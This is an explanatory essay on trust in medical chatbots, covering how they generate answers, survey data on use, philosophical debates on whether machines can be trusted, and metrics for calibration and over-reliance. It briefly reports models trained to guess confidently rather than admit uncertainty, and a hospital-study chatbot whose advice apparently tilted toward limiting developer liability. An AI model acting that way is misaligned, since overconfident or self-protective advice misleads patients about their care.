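# Calibrating user trust in medical chatbots: ethics and regulation

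## Medical uses of chatbots and the people involved

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers questions about health in ordinary language. People ask chatbots what a rash might be, what a blood test means and whether two medicines can be taken together. Doctors and nurses also consult them about diagnoses and treatments and use them to write up notes. The chatbots now in wide use run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their answers are often right but sometimes dangerously wrong, and a reader without medical training may have no way to tell which.

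Calibrating trust means matching a person's trust in a system to how well the system does the task at hand. People can trust a chatbot too much or too little. Someone with a blood clot in the lung may stay at home because they believe a chatbot's false reassurance, or because they dismiss its correct advice to go to hospital.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

*Generative AI in Medicine* (Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model's task as estimating p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each possible next word given the words so far. The chatbot picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the text so far is "The usual adult dose of ibuprofen is", the model gives a high probability to a few numbers, because many pages continue that sentence in much the same way. For a drug that hardly anyone has written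 about, the model spreads the probability thinly over many numbers, but the chatbot can still pick one, and the sentence reads just as smoothly.

Developers usually train such a model in three phases. They first fit it to a huge body of text from the internet, then to examples of questions followed by good responses. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind those people prefer. Some products also fetch documents when a user asks a question, such as a patient's last lab results, and add them to the text that the model continues. This gives the model better material to work from, but it still generates the answer one probable word at a time.

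A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers train and grade their models. Most tests reward a right answer and give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining would score higher. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human ratings also encourages confident answers, because raters often prefer them to hedged ones.

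Researchers disagree about how far better training could reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and also evidence that larger models contain usable signals of their own uncertainty. These findings can both be true, because the proof doesn't show how often a model will hallucinate on a particular topic, such as ibuprofen.

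A chatbot can also do harm by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test for medical AI, distinguishes commission (recommending an inappropriate action) from omission (leaving out an appropriate one). Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, quotes an example from Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami. Someone types that they are tired all the time and asks which supplements help. The chatbot will probably list iron and a couple of vitamins, but it may well not mention thyroid disease, sleep apnoea or depression, any of which would need a proper assessment.

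Other omissions happen before the advice begins. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to question patients, whose most common failure was skipping a safety question. It sometimes did not ask about current medicines or allergies, or did not rule out an emergency when the patient reported severe symptoms. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compared 30 models and found more omissions than errors in 29 of them. Omissions are also harder for patients to catch, because patients can look up a statement they doubt but may not realize that a warning is missing.

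### Four kinds of deployment

In the simplest case, someone asks a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, a health question. More than 40 million people a day do this, according to Smithsonian magazine, which cites a report by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. The chatbot has little information beyond what the person types. OpenAI sets guardrails, which are built-in limits on what a chatbot will say or do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Directional AI Advice* that, in its April 2025 guidelines, the company told its models to offer medical information without definitive advice and to refer users to licensed professionals.

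A consumer health product also lets the chatbot use the person's own records. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users in January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and fitness apps, and where health information would never flow back into other chats. But among people with access, more than 70 percent of health conversations took place outside that space. When the company began releasing the product to US adults in July, it gave up the strict separation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a design in which the chatbot can draw on connected records in any conversation. It can compare a new lab result with old ones, or allow for a recent injury when someone is planning a weekend with the family.

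OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), adds that updates can arrive unprompted, for instance when a new record comes in. The default permissions have also loosened. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked before using connected records unless the user had told it not to. For new connections since September, the default is "Allow low-risk actions", two steps looser than "Always ask". OpenAI also warns that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Throughout, the company has described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

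OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare for use in clinical settings. Both support compliance with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records. Shanmugam and colleagues list the tasks clinicians give to language models: drafting notes from recorded consultations, drafting replies to patients' messages, searching long records, and widening the set of diagnoses a doctor considers. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* cites an American Medical Association survey on AI in general, in which 81 percent of physicians used it to keep up with research and help with records, about double the share in 2023.

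Some systems act before a clinician reviews their output. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Tao and colleagues in which a chatbot took patients' histories, made preliminary diagnoses and ordered tests before the consultation. The chatbot shortened the time specialists spent with patients and improved coordination. A pilot in Utah goes further and lets an AI system renew some prescriptions. A doctor can correct a draft note before anyone acts on it, but when a system orders tests, the patient may have had blood drawn before a doctor reviews the order.

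### What each party can see and control

The model developer trains the underlying model and sets its guardrails. It sees the model's test results, and users' conversations as far as its privacy terms allow, but it never examines a patient. Its choices can still affect patients' care. In the main experiment of Chen and colleagues, which covered over 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, randomly chosen patients got access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6 percent of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5 percent of its discussions of them. Although only 17 percent of the patients with access used the chatbot, access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87 percent, and raised the share with diagnostic testing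 by 2.7 points, from 23 percent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation exposes a developer to legal risk and a needless test does not. The conversation logs cannot prove a motive, but OpenAI's guidelines list protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. It is unclear whether patients fared better or worse, because the experiment could not separate needless prescriptions from useful ones.

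The product developer builds the application around the model. It decides which records reach the model, what the screen shows and which permissions are on by default. OpenAI develops both the model and the product for ChatGPT Health, though at the January launch it relied on another company, b.well, to connect to US healthcare providers. Other product developers may license a model, in which case they control the screen and the defaults without having seen how the model was made.

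A deployer is the hospital, clinic or company that puts a system into use with patients or staff. It chooses the tool, decides who will use it and can check the output against its own records. A person who uses ChatGPT at home has no hospital to make these choices or checks. Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that selling directly to consumers can bypass institutional oversight and shift risk onto users. They add that when advice contributes to an injury, dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and health care institutions is hard in practice.

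Clinicians can examine the patient, read the record and, if they see the software's output, reject it. They learn that a patient consulted a chatbot at home only if the patient tells them. Patients know their own symptoms and decide what to type and whether to act on the reply, but they know the least about the software, even when it is used in the clinic. Healthcare Dive reports a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly half of US adults were unsure whether anyone had used AI in their care, and 53 percent said they had little or no say in whether it was used.

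### How many people ask, and why

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32 percent had sought health information or advice from AI in the past year, including 29 percent who asked about physical health and 16 percent who asked about mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80 percent) or used a search engine (68 percent). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for Pew in June and put the share at 34 percent. The two polls worded their questions differently but got similar results on what people ask.

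| Purpose | KFF, physical health, past year | Kikuchi and colleagues, ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms (KFF includes general facts about conditions) | 27% | 25% |
| Test results and diagnoses | 19% | 20% (lab results), 22% (a doctor's diagnosis) |
| Treatments | 19% | 22% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 16% | 15% |

These figures are shares of all adults. The quarter who use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms are doing something close to diagnosis, which OpenAI says its health product is not intended for.

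The most common reason people gave KFF for using AI for health was wanting quick information, which 65 percent of users called a major reason. Another major reason, cited by 36 percent, was feeling more comfortable looking things up in private, and 28 percent cited test results that arrived before they could discuss them with anyone. Fewer cited cost or access. The price of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19 percent of users overall and 32 percent of those with household incomes below $40,000. Eighteen percent had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, and this share was 38 percent among users under 30 and 6 percent among those aged 50 and over. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, roughly two in ten said that they had no time to make an appointment, or that a provider had ignored or dismissed them in the past.

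Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48 percent of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults, which suggests that chatbots do not mainly serve people who are shut out of medicine. KFF's 19 percent who could not afford a provider make up about 6 percent of all adults. That is still millions of people, and for some of them the alternative to the chatbot may be no advice at all. Of those who asked AI about physical health, 58 percent later followed up with a health care provider, compared with 42 percent of those who asked about mental health.

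In January, OpenAI reported that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, based on its own analysis of conversations. By July, it put the figure above 300 million. Both figures include everything from worried questions about chest pain to questions about workouts, without separating them.

Using the same June survey, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that Americans are generally willing to let AI handle both administrative and medical tasks, as long as a human oversees it. About 47 percent expect AI to worsen relations between patients and doctors, while 10 percent expect it to improve them.

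People who already use chatbots for health mostly like them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 5 percent called the information unhelpful. In the KFF poll, 69 percent of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who had not. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of such information, so the results may depend a good deal on how pollsters ask the question. None of these polls checked the answers that people had received. A patient may call an answer helpful because it was correct, or because it was quick, clear and free, so the polls cannot show whether 69 percent is too high or too low. They also leave open how much trust is right for a given question and system, and which party must ensure that patients and clinicians have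 that much and no more.

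## What it means to trust a chatbot with a health question

A poll can show that most users trust a chatbot's health information without showing whether they should. *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, makes this criticism of trust polls in general. Trust helps people when they place it in trustworthy agents and harms them otherwise, so figures on attitudes alone are of little use to someone deciding whom to trust. She notes that they are more useful to those who want to influence the people polled. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), O'Neill had already called the wish for more trust in society "a stupid aim". Sensible people want to trust only those who deserve it, meaning those who are reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand.

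In this debate, trust is an attitude in which a person expects a system or its maker to serve them well where they could get hurt. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's answers. Trustworthiness is the system's competence, honesty and dependability for a given task. A patient can trust a chatbot but never act on its advice, or take a tablet it suggested despite deep misgivings.

### Baier on goodwill and vulnerability

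Both sides of the dispute over medical AI draw on Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier considers a local shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. People with nowhere else to go will still shop there. They rely on the shop if they count on the new security guards to scare off the poisoner, or on the shopkeeper's concern for profits. To trust the shopkeeper, they must also count on the shopkeeper's good will, a wish that customers come to no harm. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have betrayed them, because they only relied on him. Baier first defines trust as a kind of "accepted vulnerability", in which people leave someone able to harm them but do not expect that person to act out of malice or indifference.

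Baier also treats trust as a three-term relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. In *Trust*, Baier (1991) argues that this discretion separates trustworthiness from "mechanical dependability". If a friend's bank sends you the same flowers every birthday on a standing order, you can depend on the flowers, but they would be a poor reason to call the friend trustworthy. Trusting people means letting them judge how to serve your welfare and giving them the benefit of the doubt for a while.

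People who ask a chatbot about their health give it considerable discretion over what to tell them. Someone who asks which supplements help with tiredness, for example, leaves it to the chatbot whether to mention thyroid disease as a possible cause. A doctor could use that discretion with good or ill will, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to trust a machine that has neither.

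### The argument that people cannot trust machines

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. One version of the argument goes like this:

1. Trusting someone involves more than relying on them.
2. The extra element is a belief about motives: the other party bears you goodwill, or takes your interests into account because they are yours.
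3. AI systems have no motives.
4. So AI systems are not proper objects of trust.

Hatherley supports the first premise with two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do it again next week. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, relies on Dr Smith, his doctor of 15 years. Brendan trusts Dr Smith, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane. For the second premise, Hatherley cites Baier and others, including Russell Hardin, who wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if its programmers had built it to discover and serve his interests.

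The other version concerns obligation. Trusting you to do something means thinking you ought to do it, whereas merely relying on you means predicting that you will. My trust also puts you under an obligation to try. But only someone we could blame for failing can have an obligation. When an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, it makes little sense to blame the system, and people look instead to its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that we can rely on an AI system, as we rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it in this sense.

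Hatherley considers only trust between persons, not trust in institutions. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether someone may trust OpenAI, or a hospital that has chosen a chatbot for its patients. The warning about medicine also depends on a forecast. If AI remains a tool like the stethoscope, Hatherley expects little effect on trust between patients and doctors. But if AI outperforms doctors and they have to defer to it, patients will depend on the judgement of something they cannot trust. People who ask a chatbot at home are already in that position, with no doctor in between.

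Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, also prefer reliance to trust, but for a political reason. Governments and technology companies worry about a "public trust deficit" in medical AI and try to close it with voluntary ethics codes. Kerasidou and colleagues reply that the public has already explained its doubts and nobody has dealt with them. They cite care.data, an English scheme to reuse primary care records, which failed after people objected to commercial involvement and the loss of privacy. In their view, asking for trust means asking people to depend on companies that remain free to let them down. They would start with reliance and let trust come later, if the companies earned it. By reliance they mean dependence backed by proven capacity and enforceable law, so that a company behaves predictably because it would lose by doing otherwise.

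This "reliance" is more than behaviour, since millions of people already act on chatbot advice even though little law governs it. Penalties also secure good conduct only where they apply. Chen and colleagues suspect that fear of liability may lead a company to make its chatbot cautious about antibiotics but not about tests. A company can be predictable in this way without serving the patient.

### Replies in defence of trusting medical AI

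*Configuring ethical AI in healthcare*, a Lancaster University research project, shares Kerasidou and colleagues' preference for reliance but disputes the contrast between people and machines. It points out that patients in a doctor's office trust the person with the stethoscope, not just any human who happens to be there. Trust in a doctor already depends on equipment, bodies of knowledge and regulators, so it cannot consist only of goodwill between two people.

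Other critics reject the premise about motives. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. *Trust in Medical AI*, an article on diabetes apps, distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI. Both involve reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and risk to someone vulnerable, but trust in AI does not require the machine to have human traits. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes "e-trust", developed by Taddeo and others, which can exist between people and artificial agents. People hand tasks to digital devices without supervising them because nobody has time to assess each device every time they use it.

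The premise about obligation looks weaker still. Baier allows that trust can be unwanted, or unknown to the person trusted. It is hard to see how Brendan's trust could create a duty for Dr Smith if she never learned of it. Hatherley addresses this by limiting the claim to trust that patients have communicated, and concedes that trusting a dermatologist to take out your wisdom teeth would be a mistake. But Dr Smith seems to owe Brendan competent care because she is his doctor, and would still owe it if he had stopped trusting her.

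Hanhart and Zohar (2026) take a middle position in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. They adopt an account by Ferrario and colleagues on which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing the checks on whatever makes it reliable. Trust in this sense doesn't require goodwill, but it is a poor attitude to take towards a diagnosis. On this account, automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence, sets in when a clinician stops checking. Hanhart and Zohar therefore argue that clinicians should trust only those who can answer for their conduct, such as the developer, the regulator and the hospital. Clinicians should rely on, rather than trust, the output for a particular patient, and only as far as they have validated it.

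One example is IDx-DR, a device that reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a physician's review. In its main trial, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. Even with the same device and regulatory clearance, a negative result is less reliable in a clinic where the disease is more common. At the trial's accuracy rates, if 10 percent of patients have the disease, about 1.5 percent of those who test negative have it anyway. If 30 percent have it, that share rises to about 5.7 percent.

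Hanhart and Zohar overstate their case when they say that clearance, adoption and published performance together never warrant reliance on an output for an individual. A doctor who prescribes a drug also reasons from a trial population to a single person, and could hardly practise otherwise. Their sounder point is that someone must ask whether this patient resembles the people in the trial. This is harder with a general-purpose chatbot than with IDx-DR, because users ask about everything from rashes to chemotherapy and no single trial covers them all.

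A different defence treats motives as part of trust but allows them to be the developer's. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini and colleagues base justified trust on competence and alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines competence trust as trust that an assistant has the skills to do what people expect of it, and alignment trust as trust that the assistant, its developers or both have the right motives. Hatherley would object to attributing motives to the assistant, but the objection doesn't apply to the developer, which consists of people with plans and incentives. A chatbot might answer health questions very well while its developer earned more by keeping users in conversation than by sending them to a doctor. Its users would then have grounds for competence trust but not for alignment trust.

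Hatherley is probably right that nobody can trust a chatbot the way Brendan trusts Dr Smith. But someone can expect a chatbot to get a dose right, and calibration requires only that this expectation can be too high or too low for the system in question. The only mistake would be to treat the chatbot as though it cared how things turn out.

### Four conditions and the "epistemic placebo"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which trust can be warranted. Justified trust is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. Well-grounded trust succeeds in picking out someone trustworthy. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026), an essay in the journal *Healthcare*, turns the question into four conditions for hospitals to consider:

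- **Verifiability:** can someone check the output against a known source?
- **Contextual fit:** does the level of oversight match the clinical risk?
- **Harm assessment:** has anyone worked out what could go wrong if this output is incorrect?
- **Reversibility:** can people undo or correct a decision that turns out to be wrong?

The importance of each criterion for trust depends on the task. For a draft referral letter, contextual fit matters most and a quick review is enough. For a claim that two drugs must not be combined, verifiability matters most, and the essay calls for a traceable citation and a formal audit. Authoritative wording cannot replace a source. The essay cites a test in which 20 language models accepted false medical information 31.7 percent of the time, and 46.1 percent when the researchers wrote it in the style of hospital discharge notes.

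Suppose someone at home asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood thinner. The answer is verifiable, because they can check it with a pharmacist or on the package leaflet. Contextual fit is poor, because a wrong "yes" could cause serious bleeding and nobody reviews the answer. The developer may have assessed that harm in general, but not for this person. A wrong "yes" is also less reversible than a wrong "no", because the person can take a skipped painkiller the next day but can't undo a bleed. By these conditions, a cautious "no, ask your pharmacist" deserves trust more readily than a "yes", even from the same system with the same error rate.

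Verifiability and trust are in some tension. As the Stanford entry observes, we would not need to trust people if we were guaranteed that they would come through. A patient who looks up every answer has in effect stopped trusting the chatbot. The verifiability condition makes more sense if it requires only that patients be able to check answers. They can then check the ones that matter most and adjust their trust in the rest.

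The same essay coins the term "epistemic placebo" for a governance measure that claims to provide oversight of AI outputs and creates a documented appearance of compliance, but lacks at least one of four elements: a designated reviewer with relevant competence, a specified review process, enforceable consequences for non-compliance, and an auditable record. For example, a hospital has an epistemic placebo if its policy states that clinicians review all AI-drafted messages but it has named no reviewer and keeps no record of what anyone changed. The term does not apply if the hospital has documented the gap and set a date for closing it. It describes the measure, not a patient's feeling of reassurance, so a notice telling users to see a doctor qualifies only if it also suggests that someone has reviewed the answer.

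The definition doesn't quite match actual protection. A careful doctor who corrects every draft but keeps no log would count as part of a placebo, while a bored one who approves everything within a fully documented process would not. The essay presents its framework as a proposal that needs testing. One of its hypotheses is that labels such as "EU AI Act compliant" raise trust and also make people more likely to accept misinformation. The essay concedes that the concept is "empirically empty" if experiments find no such effect.

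### Three patients

A woman with no regular doctor may think chatbots are unreliable and still follow one's advice about a hot, swollen ankle on a Saturday night because she has nothing else to go on. She relies on the chatbot without trusting it. Baier describes people in unjust or coercive systems who must leave what they value exposed, and so have no choice but "to act as if they trusted". The woman's position is milder, but she also acts as if she trusted because she lacks alternatives. A developer that measured trust by counting weekly users would wrongly include her. Bad advice would injure her as badly as it would injure someone who trusted the chatbot. The developer must owe her a duty of care too, so that duty cannot come only from users' trust.

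The next patient trusts the company's name. He has used its chatbot for years to write letters and plan holidays, and now he asks it about pains in his chest. On Baier's three-term analysis, in which A trusts B with C, he has good grounds for trusting the company with his letters, but his chest pain is a different C. The company's reputation is still weak evidence that this answer is reliable, because a firm with a valuable name has reason to fix dangerous faults. Hanhart and Zohar call going from trust in the makers to reliance on an output the characteristic error of algorithmic diagnosis.

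Borrowed trust can be reasonable in other settings. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports interviews with patients whose good experiences with hospitals and their staff appeared to carry over into trust in the AI those hospitals used. One patient, called Benjamin in the study, mentioned a hernia operation, a new knee joint and a shoulder. His trust is based on medical care he has received, and the professionals he trusts are accountable for using the tool. The man with chest pains has only the letters and the holidays to go on, and no clinician has chosen the chatbot for him.

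A third patient asks about a sore calf after a long flight. The chatbot tells her to seek urgent care, she goes because it sounded confident, and doctors find a blood clot. The advice was right, so this was not over-reliance, which means acting on wrong advice. But if the chatbot gets such questions right only one time in five, she trusted it far too much and was lucky. If it nearly always gets them right, her trust was well-grounded but still not justified, because a confident tone is poor evidence. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025), a statement by 18 experts, defines warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Her trust was unwarranted in both cases because it was caused by the chatbot's tone.

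In the second version her trust matches the system's trustworthiness, so by the usual definition it is calibrated, but only by accident. If the developer releases a worse model whose answers sound just as confident, her trust will stay the same. She may also take her good outcome as a reason to ask the same chatbot about her heart tablets. A measure of calibration therefore has to cover many answers, including wrong ones.

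### What the dispute changes for developers

Whichever side is right, a developer cannot shift the blame for a bad answer onto the chatbot. Hatherley denies that machines can bear responsibility, and most defenders of trust in AI consider the developer's conduct as well as the system's. The two sides disagree about whether a developer may ask users to trust a chatbot. If Hatherley is right, a chatbot designed to seem caring invites trust it can never merit, and the developer should promise only reliability. On the competence and alignment view, a developer may ask for trust if it gives evidence of the system's skill and of the developer's own motives. Kerasidou and colleagues would first require the developer to submit to enforceable rules.

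The case of the woman with the swollen ankle suggests that the duties should not depend on trust. They could rest instead on principles from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, which Baier set out in her 1991 lectures. One requires people to take due care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations if relying on those expectations would cause them significant loss. Another requires anyone who has raised such expectations, deliberately or carelessly, to prevent the resulting losses. Both could apply to a company that led people to expect sound medical advice, whether or not anyone trusted the chatbot. Baier doubts that we fully accept these principles, given how freely advertisers manipulate people. The law can also proceed without settling the philosophy. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, the outcome of an expert workshop, notes that trust is not a legal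 concept, though clear duties and liability rules can produce it.

Baier's (1986) test for a decent trust relationship is whether it would survive if each party knew what the other was relying on. It usually would if they were relying on love or professional pride, but not if they were relying on ignorance or gullibility. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, accuse AI companies of marketing their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility when the products fail. If a company counts on its users to believe the advertisement and overlook the disclaimer, the relationship fails Baier's test. She admits that the test suits lasting relationships between two parties better than brief encounters or networks of trust, and a health question typed into a chatbot may involve both a brief encounter and a network.

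## Calibrated trust and how it is measured

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, recount how the crew of a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The crew's over-reliance is an example of what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, which can lead people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions. The mill operators showed the opposite failure, disuse, in which people reject what automation can do.

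Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, as the definitions above do, and describe how one leads to the other. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and their trust shapes what they intend to do. They act on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Measures of trust and reliance can therefore differ even when both are accurate.

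### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

They add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95 percent of questions about when to take a medicine and 60 percent of questions about rashes that users describe in words. Someone who expects it to be right 80 percent of the time on medicines and 78 percent on rashes has poor resolution, because a 35-point gap in capability produces only a 2-point gap in trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is high when people trust particular functions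 of a system to different degrees, and low when they have one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by a new situation.

Trust in a medical chatbot is calibrated only if it matches how trustworthy the chatbot is at the specific task. A man who trusts a chatbot about his chest pains because it writes good letters is applying the same level of trust to two very different tasks.

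Lee and See's definition is hard to apply when trust and accuracy are measured in different units. For example, nobody can say whether a trust score of five out of seven matches an accuracy of 90 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people how likely they think an answer is to be right, and then checking how often such answers are right.

### A model's calibration and a user's

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be right. Its confidence may be a figure it states in its reply or a probability that researchers read from its internal calculations. A user is well calibrated if their confidence in the model's answers matches how often those answers are right. Users of a well-calibrated model can still be badly calibrated, because they normally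 see only its prose.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for every question. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

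The researchers used two measures. For expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (number of answers in the group ÷ total answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If a model is 80 percent confident in 50 answers but gets 70 percent of them right, and is 60 percent confident in another 50 and gets 60 percent right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures discrimination as the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

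Users did much worse than the models on both measures. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for the trivia, while participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants' confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.29), mostly because they were overconfident. People who thought they knew the subject did no better on this measure than those who did not.

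Longer explanations also made participants more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues varied how much certainty the models expressed in words, participants' confidence rose and fell with it. In a simulation that matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, though participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one, although a patient in that position could ask a pharmacist.

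This experiment probably overstates how overconfident people are in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. A participant who expected 80 percent may have had a reasonable view of chatbots in general and met an unusually hard set of questions. The models are also old, and the test was not medical. The hard questions are a weaker explanation for participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since a hard set gives people plenty of errors to find.

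### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Confidence is still only a belief, and people are injured by what they do. The simplest measures of reliance are two rates:

Over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so researchers know less about the harm from ignoring good AI advice.

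Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to see a doctor today, and gets 90 right. Omar accepts every answer. His over-reliance rate is 10/10, or 100 percent, and his under-reliance rate is zero. Ruth accepts 80 of the 90 right answers and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Her over-reliance rate is 40 percent and her under-reliance rate is 10/90, or about 11 percent.

Ines is 90 percent confident in every answer, which matches the chatbot's accuracy, so her calibration error is zero. But she is as confident in the 10 wrong answers as in the right ones, so she cannot spot any of the errors, and her AUC is 0.5 if ties count as half.

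A single overall score can hide these differences. Omar makes 90 correct decisions. Ruth makes 86, because she accepts 80 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones. Omar looks better even though he caught none of the wrong answers. *Knowing About Knowing* defines the agreement fraction as the share of decisions that match the system's advice. Ruth's is 84 percent, but someone who accepts 74 right answers and all 10 wrong ones would get the same score.

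Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, use a better index, which they call calibrated trust. It is the share of right answers that people follow minus the share of wrong answers that they follow. Omar scores 100 − 100 = 0 and Ruth scores 89 − 40 = 49. But someone who rejects every answer also scores zero, so the index is most useful alongside the two rates.

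It would be unfair to blame Ines for missing errors that nobody could have found. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which have no recognisable pattern, from systematic ones, which people may learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, the most accurate policy is to always follow the system if it is more accurate than you on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Judging case by case improves accuracy only when some errors are systematic. If a chatbot regularly gets children's doses wrong, its users can learn to watch for those errors, but only if somebody tells them about the pattern or they discover it themselves.

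### What the person would have done without the chatbot

The simple rates don't measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind. If Ruth already believed the right answer, the fact that she accepted it from the chatbot shows little about how much she relies on the chatbot. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise their decision. They keep only the cases where the person and the system initially disagree and one of them is right.

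| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

From these outcomes come two measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

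Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

RAIR is the share of a person's own mistakes that they correct after receiving right advice. RSR is the share of their own right decisions that they keep after receiving wrong advice.

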